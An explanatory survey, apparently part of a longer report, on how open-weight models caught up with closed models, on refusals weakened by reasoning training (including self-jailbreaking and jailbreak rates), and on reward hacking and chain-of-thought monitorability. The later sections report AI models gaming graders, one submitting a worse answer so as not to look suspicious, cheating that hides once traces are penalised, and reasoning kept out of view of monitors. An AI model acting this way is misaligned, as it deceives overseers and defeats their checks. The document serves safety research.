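Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests can cover the whole history of language models, because each one soon becomes too easy. They divide that history into periods, use different tests for each, and measure how long open-weight developers took to match a closed model from the start of the period. They conclude that the delay halves with each new period.

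| Period | Closed model | Open-weight match | Catch-up time | Average gap between closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days |

The first catch-up time, 17 months, runs from March 2023 to July 2024. The second, 8.5 months, is half as long. The third is either 4.8 months (56% of the second) or 6 months (71%), depending on which pair of models is compared. Cloutier and colleagues include both pairs because experts disagree about which closed model led at the start of the agent period. Many regard Opus 4.5 as the beginning of reliable agents, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the tests. Three periods give only two steps to compare, which is too few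 to establish a trend.

The figure for the reasoning period is particularly uncertain. The original R1 scored 12.1 points below the closed leader on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, so they measure catch-up to R1-0528, the May 2025 update. On the index that Raschka uses, the original R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days, or 4.3 months. If 4.3 months is right, catch-up took slightly longer in the agent period than in the reasoning period.

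Other tests give the opposite result. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) uses WeirdML, a private test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. After 11 months, no open-weight model had matched o1 on it, including R1-0528 and newer models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Depending on the tests used, open-weight developers took 4.3 months, 8.5 months or more than 11 months to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

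Closed developers were also releasing models much faster by the agent period. When they averaged one release every 120 days, a lag of 8.5 months was about two releases. At one every 51 days, a lag of 4.8 months is about three releases, and 6 months is between three and four. This doesn't mean open-weight models have fallen further behind, because a new release is often a smaller step than it used to be. But open-weight models can match the first closed model of a period sooner without getting closer to the newest one.

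### Unreleased models and delayed releases

Every lag here is measured from a closed model's public release, but closed developers don't release everything they train. Epoch AI notes that they may hold back their strongest models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which would make its estimate of the lag too short. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

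Even a released model may have been ready for months before it came out. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of up to 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the related Mythos model in mid-February 2026. If a closed developer waits 114 days and an open-weight developer waits 20, a 64-day lag between their releases means a 158-day lag between the ends of their training runs.

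Open-weight developers sometimes delay releases too. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it completed safety tests. Nobody outside these companies has enough dates to correct for both open and closed developers' delays. Cloutier and colleagues reject the idea that more safety testing explains the shorter catch-up times, because the delay before GPT-4's release shows that long waits are not new.

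Whether to correct for delays depends on the question. The time between releases is the right measure for someone choosing a model, who needs to know what is available now. The time between training runs would be a better measure of how quickly one developer can learn to do what another has done, and by that measure published lags are probably too short.

### Separating reasoning training from the rest

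An index score measures the whole model, so K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag reflects its base model, training environments and any outputs it may have learned from, as well as its reinforcement learning. A developer with an excellent reinforcement learning method and a weak base model could have the same lag as one with a weak method and an excellent base model.

Two 2026 releases come closer to isolating the effect of post-training, because each reuses its predecessor's base model. eWeek reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and credits all the gains to more reinforcement learning and new synthetic environments. The company measured a 50% improvement on its own coding test, but outsiders cannot check that result.

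Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which share a base model, allow an independent comparison. When K3's weights came out in late July, it trailed the closed frontier by 95 days, matching the frontier of late April. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days after K3's, and it matched the closed frontier of 1 September. Moonshot had therefore covered about 130 days of closed developers' progress in 100 days. Maier reports that Moonshot used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning.

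This is good evidence that post-training can still improve a strong base model quickly, but post-training includes more than learning to reason. Moonshot may also have trained on GPT-6 Astra's outputs, as The Information reported, in which case some of the progress came from a closed model. To measure how much of the remaining gap comes from reasoning training, someone would have to apply a closed developer's post-training to an open-weight base model, or an open-weight developer's post-training to a closed base model, and compare the results. Only a closed developer could run either experiment, because outsiders have neither its post-training method nor its base model.

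## Effects on refusals and misuse

Instruction-tuned models usually refuse requests for help with crime or violence because developers train them to. Reasoning training uses mostly mathematics and code, yet in controlled studies it has made models far more likely to answer such requests. A modest amount of safety training restores most of the refusals, so a released model's behaviour depends heavily on whatever safety training its developer added and, if the model is open-weight, also on any changes people make after downloading it.

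### Refusals lost to harmless training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearest before-and-after comparisons. It tested s1.1-32B, the version of s1 trained on 1,000 of R1's traces, against its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both models received the same 1,000 harmful questions from a collection called BeaverTails, and an automatic classifier judged their answers. The starting model answered harmfully 16.7% of the time and s1.1-32B 60.4%. The average score on three reasoning tests rose from 40.8% to 63.4% over the same training. LIMO, which was trained from the same starting model, answered harmfully 29.5% of the time.

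Many of these answers would do little damage. The example Huang and colleagues print is a request for a Spanish swear word. The rates measure how often a model departs from a refusal policy, not how dangerous it is.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared reasoning models with the models they were built on, using StrongReject, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests. The reasoning models came from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. A language model rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5, and the threshold for a harmful answer was 2, so these rates may include some fairly mild answers.

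Researchers already knew that fine-tuning an ordinary model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and usually attributed this to forgetting. Yong and Bach found that the reasoning models could still identify harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them. But in many traces, the model supplied an innocent purpose that the user had not mentioned, such as research or a story, and then answered. In more than 85% of these cases, the trace had already described the request as harmful or illegal.

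Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. Self-jailbreaking occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the loss. The models do not seem to have copied it directly from their training data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for the most common self-jailbreaking phrases, such as "maybe the user", and found none.

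The researchers also tested whether these sentences cause the harmful answers or merely come before them. In 102 cases, they stopped s1.1-7B's trace at such a sentence, had the model write a different one, and compared how the two affected its internal activity. The original sentences strengthened a pattern associated with compliance and weakened one associated with seeing a request as harmful, while the replacements changed almost nothing. When the researchers artificially strengthened the harm-related pattern again, the model refused more often.

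Most of this evidence concerns models trained on another model's reasoning traces. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning alone weakens refusals. Yong and Bach give two examples of models trained only with reinforcement learning, UniReason and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA. But the Nemotron model came from the ProRL experiment, which started from a model distilled from R1, so its refusals may have been weak before NVIDIA trained it. UniReason, trained on 47,000 mathematics examples, is better evidence.

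### What the distilled models started from

DeepSeek's distilled models also answer many harmful requests, but most of them started from models that had few refusals to remove. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists five of the six starting models as base models, which have had no refusal training. Huang and colleagues treat the 32B model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and report a rise in harmful answers from 16.7% to 50.7%. If *SafeChain*'s list is right, those figures don't compare the same model before and after distillation.

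The exception is the 70B model, which DeepSeek built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 350 pairs of answers from the two models. It judged the original model's answer safer in 45.7% of the pairs and the distilled model's in 32.3%. This suggests that distillation weakened an existing safeguard, though pairwise comparisons don't show by how much.

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models. On StrongReject, R1 gave safe responses 84.7% of the time, while its distilled models ranged from 19.2% for the smallest to 55.3% for the largest. DeepSeek used its safety reward model on R1 but not on the distilled models, which may explain much of the difference.

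Repeating a request also raises the chance of getting an unsafe response. On a smaller set of 60 requests, 58.7% of the 32B student's responses were safe, but only 31.7% of the requests got a safe response on all five tries.

The effect of reasoning training on refusals can depend heavily on the developer. Two other models in the test, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and NovaSky's Sky-T1, both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and learned to reason. QwQ responded safely to 97.1% of the StrongReject requests and Sky-T1 to 51.4%, so reasoning training does not have to destroy refusals. QwQ's advantage was smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests (64.0% to 50.4%). It isn't clear what Alibaba did differently, because it keeps QwQ's training data secret.

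### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had already published a way of using a model's reasoning to make it safer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), from December of that year, describes how the company taught its o-series models to reason about written safety rules:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model a set of requests together with the relevant rules. The model reasons about the rules and answers, and a reward model that can read the rules filters the results.
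3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. To reproduce the reasoning, the model now has to know the rules itself.
4. The same reward model scores new answers in a round of reinforcement learning.

In earlier methods, developers used such rules only to label or rank answers, so the model had to infer them from examples. OpenAI's method also needs no traces or answers written by people. The company reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI did not report in its post how the safety training affected o1's reasoning scores. It also kept the training data private, so other developers had to make their own.

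### Open repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to stop the model from reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues forced DeepSeek's 32B student to start with an empty trace, its safe responses on StrongReject rose from 50.5% to 99.7%. This fits Yong and Bach's account, because a model with no trace cannot use its reasoning to justify answering. But forcing the model to reason for much longer than usual also helped, raising the figure to 76.4%. Neither method is practical for everyday use, since skipping the trace gives up the benefit of reasoning and lengthening it takes a lot of compute.

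Other repairs fine-tune the model on safe answers. For the SafeChain dataset, Jiang and colleagues had DeepSeek's 70B student answer 50,000 requests five times each and kept the 40,000 requests whose answers were all safe. More than half of these requests were harmless. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) followed OpenAI's idea more closely. They wrote rules for eight kinds of harm, based on the usage policies of large AI companies, and had R1 reason about the relevant rules before answering 41,000 harmful requests. GPT-4o then graded the results, and the team kept 1,000 of the best.

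Huang and colleagues tried a much cruder set of 1,000 examples, each with the same short trace followed by a refusal. The table shows all three results. The teams used different tests, so only the before-and-after changes are meaningful.

| Safety data | Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short refusals | s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4% → 32.5% |
| 1,000 SafeChain examples | s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4% → 56.3% |
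| All 40,000 SafeChain examples | DeepSeek's 7B student | 63.6% → 46.6% | 83.4% → 83.6% (MATH-500 only) |
| 1,000 STAR-1 examples | DeepSeek's 7B student | 54.6% → 6.7% | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| 1,000 STAR-1 examples | DeepSeek's 32B student | 31.6% → 3.9% | 74.8% → 76.1% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. It probably learned to keep its traces short on every subject. Jiang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the 7B student on direct answers from GPT-3.5. The share of safe responses on StrongReject rose to 95.2%, but the model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. With SafeChain's longer traces, the programming score was 39.6%.

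Huang and colleagues named this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax, and they describe it as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results with SafeChain suggest that the size of the loss depends on the data. They used only 1,000 of its examples, all harmful requests, so the training included no harmless questions. The loss also varied between models. On GPQA, s1.1-32B lost 7.1 points, while DeepSeek's 32B student of R1 lost only 1.0. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because SafeChain's text, which came from another of R1's students, was familiar to it. But its share of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%, and the LIMO model's share did not fall at all.

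STAR-1 has the best combination of safety and reasoning results. Across five of DeepSeek's distilled models, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 40 points, while the average reasoning score fell by 1.1 points. Some individual test scores fell further, with the 7B model losing 5.5 points on the programming test HumanEval and 4.6 on GPQA. All five models ended up safer than the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of the same size.

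The repaired models also refused too many harmless requests. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Wang and colleagues found that the two STAR-1 models they tested avoided needless refusals on it only 68.9% of the time. Developers still have to choose between refusing some legitimate users and helping some harmful ones. Adding up to 915 harmless examples to the training data raised the XSTest figure to 78.1%, but the share of safe answers on the other tests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

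Safety data made for ordinary chatbots may not work as well on reasoning models. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from the STAR-1 safety dataset and trained on only the answers, three reasoning models averaged 18.5 points lower on safety than when trained with the traces. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did better without the traces.

Adding safety examples during reasoning training may take even less extra work. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its starting model with 50 STAR-1 examples among the 1,000 reasoning examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on GPQA and MATH-500, though about 37% of its safe answers still followed a trace that contained self-jailbreaking. If this holds for larger models, a team copying an open reasoning recipe could keep most refusals by adding a few safety examples, with little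 loss of reasoning performance. Yong and Bach urge developers to stop releasing models with reasoning training alone, as many early projects did.

Later work has tried to lower the tax further. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, including shortening safety traces and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies the method behind reasoning training to safety. It fine-tunes a model on safety reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning with several verifiable rewards to examples of moderate difficulty.

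Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when they seem to use the same test. Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both ran DeepSeek's 14B student on StrongReject with the same safety classifier and no random sampling, but one team measured 42.8% safe responses and the other 68.4%. Their figures for the 7B student differ by less than a percentage point.

### R1 with and without its filter

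In its own tests, DeepSeek compared R1 with V3, which has the same base model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English about crime, discrimination, harm to people and ethics. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek preferred a safe answer with a warning to a plain refusal. It then combined the questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks.

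| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

R1 was somewhat less safe than V3 on plain questions and much less safe against jailbreaks. R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal behaviour, compared with 17.3% for V3 and 22.5% for GPT-4o. The supplement reports these figures but contradicts them by saying that R1 did exceptionally well on these questions.

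The two models were closer on five of six public tests, where R1 averaged 96.1% and V3 averaged 96.4%. On the sixth, HarmBench, R1 scored 35.0% and V3 scored 67.0%. DeepSeek traced R1's low score largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Across 50 languages, R1's safety score was 74.2% and V3's was 75.3%. R1's clearest weakness is therefore its response to deliberate manipulation. The comparison can't show whether reasoning training caused this weakness, because DeepSeek also gave the two models different safety training.

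DeepSeek's service uses a filter that is separate from R1. The filter checks each user message against a list of keywords, sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review, and withdraws answers that break DeepSeek's rules. It reduced the share of R1's answers that were unsafe under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%, mostly through refusals. People who download R1 don't get the filter, but DeepSeek published the review prompt and recommends that they build a similar filter.

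### Government tests of Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, similarly reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The announcement is partly promotional and quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", but its 94% figure is not far from DeepSeek's own 85.9%.

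Reasoning training alone cannot explain this gap, because the American models in the evaluation included GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss, which are also reasoning models. The developers' safety work seems a more likely cause.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better than earlier Chinese open-weight models. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the publicly known attacks on agents took control of it. It also withstood attacks designed specifically for it longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models.

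GLM-5.2's refusals depended on whether the request sounded malicious. It never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit step by step but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI found the same gap in Kimi K3's safeguards. The model did not refuse to develop exploits or attack simulated networks. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated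 one had no defenders and its designers had left a route through it.

These evaluations don't isolate the effect of a model's training. CAISI tested the American models' refusals with their companies' filters switched on, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Both set-ups are realistic because the public can use the models that way, but a filter can make a weakly trained model look safe. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 with reasoning and the provider's filter to K3 with neither. Any difference could come from the reasoning, the filter or the different hosting companies.

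Safeguards on closed models may also limit what others can copy from them. An American official alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this made K3 weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is speculative, and any such limit did not last long, since K3.1 Pro matched a strong closed model on simulated networks a few months later.

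### What open release changes

A closed developer can add a filter after release, close an abuser's account or withdraw a model. None of these measures works on a copy someone has already downloaded. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well, so CAISI's results show only how easy the model is to misuse through prompting. Safeguards can also be weakened unintentionally. In the s1.1 results, training on 1,000 harmless examples weakened refusals.

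A developer that plans to publish weights needs to know what the model could do after someone has trained it to be harmful. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested this by trying to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It used reinforcement learning for both, with web browsing for the biology tasks and coding environments for the hacking tasks.

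The resulting models were still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they did not reach the threshold for "High" capability in the company's safety policy in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

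This test is more demanding than checking refusals, since few attackers have OpenAI's training software or expertise. But OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the result covers only the training methods available in August 2025. The weights will still be available when better methods exist. The comparison with other open-weight models also becomes less reassuring if every developer relies on it, because small increases in risk from many releases could add up to a large one.

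The conclusion doesn't carry over to the stronger models of 2026, which need their own tests. Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. This should help more than training the model to refuse, because users can train refusals away. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would show how much of that ability further training could restore.

Open release also benefits safety. Much of the research on lost refusals needed open weights. Yong and Bach could measure and change s1.1's internal activity because they had its parameters, and the SafeChain and STAR-1 researchers could retrain the models they found unsafe. Jiang and colleagues left OpenAI's o-series out of their tests because OpenAI hides its traces. CAISI could also test GLM-5.2 without depending on Z.ai.

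Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. A company testing its own software may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a closed model's filter may block that request. With an open-weight model, the company can do the work on its own computers without sharing private code. Defenders with access to the best closed models also have a head start of about five months, going by UK AISI's comparison of K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5. They can use that time to find and fix flaws before an equally capable open-weight model appears, but the fixes protect only the people who install them.

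## Reward gaming and the reliability of written reasoning

When a model stops refusing harmful requests, the change is fairly easy to detect, because anyone can send it such requests and read its answers. Reasoning training can have two side effects that are harder to detect. The model may learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task, and its written reasoning may stop showing what drives its answers.

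### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a model is trained on a problem that requires a program to decide whether a number is prime, and the tests use 2, 4, 9 and 11. A program that answers yes only for 2 and 11 passes every test and earns full marks, even though it is wrong about 3, 5, 7 and every prime above 11. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking. On a harder problem, a shortcut like this might be the only one of eight answers to pass. GRPO would then give it an advantage of +2.65 and make similar shortcuts more likely.

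Extra tests with secret numbers would catch this program, but a model can also look for answers outside the task. DeepSeek's agents, for example, retrieved answers from software package servers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a subtler case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

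### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Counting how often a model cheats does not fully show whether it has learned to do the task or to score well with the grader. The two kinds of model act the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, and differ only when it rewards something other than what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

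To measure this, they fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The second copy's documents reverse this. Both copies then get a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should break the promise more often if the model seeks reward, and the second should if the model follows its developer.

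The researchers could have put the same claims in the prompt, but a model might not treat them as true there, or might detect that it is being tested and give the answer the testers seem to want.

They applied the method to checkpoints, versions saved partway through training, from the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. These checkpoints had no safety training. An early one broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late one broke it 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise at about the same rate as in the first case, so learning that the grader wanted honesty is what changed its behaviour.

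A second set of experiments used harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to write double quotes. The researchers measured the effect as a difference in log-odds:

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the documents say the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ is how often it does so when they say the other party prefers it. By the same formula, the promise results would give a gap of 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gap changed little when the documents gave opposing preferences for two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership. If the late checkpoint were simply better at absorbing documents, both gaps should have grown.

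The trend was stronger on some tests than others, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The trend is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't show how often any product behaves this way.

### Results on open-weight models

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. The method therefore gives a high reading where we would expect one. The result also suggests that learning to cheat on particular tests makes a model more sensitive to graders generally.

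*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the growth during training. The repeat was possible because Ai2 publishes versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. The project's code, documents and test outputs are public, so the result is easy to check.

The Olmo result shows that training on checked answers need not produce reward-seeking, at least at this scale. It doesn't refute the o3 result, because Ai2's reinforcement learning was probably much smaller in scale than OpenAI's. A weaker model may also have learned less about how developers train and grade models, and so have less of a concept of a grader to follow.

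### Why varied training may encourage it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 80% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time, giving an average score of 0.53. Under GRPO's formula, the attempts that consider the grader get an average advantage of +0.54 and the others get −0.06, so thinking about the grader becomes more common even though nobody chose to reward it.

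The framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a developer spreads the same number of attempts over 1,000 environments, the model gets less practice at a trick for one company's invoice software, but working out what the checker looks for could help in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can beat other strategies even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

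The 2026 training methods made agents better at using tools by training them in more environments. If the prediction holds for large models, the same variety might also make them more reward-seeking, which would be a problem for anyone copying those methods. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covered only a few kinds of task, which may be another reason the effect didn't appear there.

### Whether a trace shows what drove the answer

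A developer could try to catch reward gaming by reading the model's reasoning. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted on the grader's preferences in 39% to 42%. Reading the reasoning would therefore have caught much of the behaviour, but not all.

A trace is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). If a model copies an answer from a file and then writes out a correct derivation, the trace is legible and seems complete but is unfaithful.

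Monitorability is broader than faithfulness. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A trace can help a monitor even if it leaves things out. But a faithful trace doesn't help if the monitor is too weak to notice the problem or colludes with the model, two of the failures listed in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

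Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* is the best-known early test of faithfulness. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in environments where a hint revealed which answer would earn the reward, even when that answer was wrong. The model learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of attempts, but in five of the six environments its trace mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

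Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model has little need to write about it. Harder misbehaviour, such as planning an attack over many steps, may require written reasoning, which makes the trace more likely to reveal it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. This finding and the one on hints can both be right, because they concern different kinds of behaviour.

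### How penalizing bad thoughts can hide them

An obvious way to discourage a model from cheating is to penalize reasoning traces that describe it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They used another model to read the traces and penalized any that revealed an intention to cheat. Those statements mostly disappeared from the traces, but much of the cheating continued.

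Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and admitting to cheating loses 1 point. An honest attempt that fails scores 0, open cheating also scores 0, and cheating without mentioning it scores 1. Training therefore favours silent cheating on problems that the model cannot solve honestly. The penalty works only if the monitor can also detect cheating that the trace doesn't mention.

A developer can cause the same damage indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that scoring only the final answer may still change the trace, because the same parameters produce the trace and the answer. A model that learns to sound agreeable in its answers may start to sound agreeable in its reasoning. The paper adds that developers who use traces to find and fix flaws in their environments may end up selecting models whose traces reveal less over several training runs. It doesn't rule out training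 on traces, because such training might also teach a model to reason more safely.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally put training pressure on their models' written reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that some of its automated graders could see the reasoning they were supposed to ignore. This affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking and, at Anthropic, 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

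OpenAI found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and concluded that the error probably did little harm. Redwood Research mostly agrees but describes damage the score could miss. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized each mention, the model could learn to leave out that one subject without otherwise changing its reasoning. The reviewer considers this unlikely.

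DeepSeek deliberately applied such pressure to R1 when it scored the reasoning traces for safety. An R1 trace that looks safe is therefore weaker evidence of safe reasoning than it would be without that scoring.

It may be possible to repair a trace without training against a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding traces that are informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which for a trace $C$ and an output $Y$ is

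$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model answers yes or no equally often, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the trace then allows a reader to predict the answer correctly 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain, and the trace has supplied 0.53.

They tried this on three models whose traces had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. However, a trace can predict an answer perfectly without giving the real reason for it. If a model follows a professor's hint and then invents an argument for the same answer, that argument would still score well.

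### Reasoning that no longer needs writing down

By late 2026 the larger concern was that models were becoming less dependent on their reasoning traces. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The other is controllability, or how well it can follow instructions about what its trace should contain. A model that is good at either could more easily keep something out of its trace.

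They found that unwritten reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that assigns each correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase controllability. They acknowledge that their measures of unwritten reasoning and controllability are imperfect, but expect reasoning traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

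OpenAI's March paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, was more hopeful. It tested 13 models with instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and some wrote in the trace that they were failing but continued to do so. Compliance with such instructions also fell more than tenfold in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

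The two findings about reinforcement learning can both be true. Mathematics training doesn't reward a model for following instructions about style, and R1-Zero also became worse at following instructions. A developer's full training includes many tasks that reward following instructions precisely, and that skill may carry over to the reasoning trace. An experiment with the narrow training that outsiders can afford could therefore give the opposite result from a frontier training run.

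UK AISI's tests of unreleased models are consistent with the November study. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

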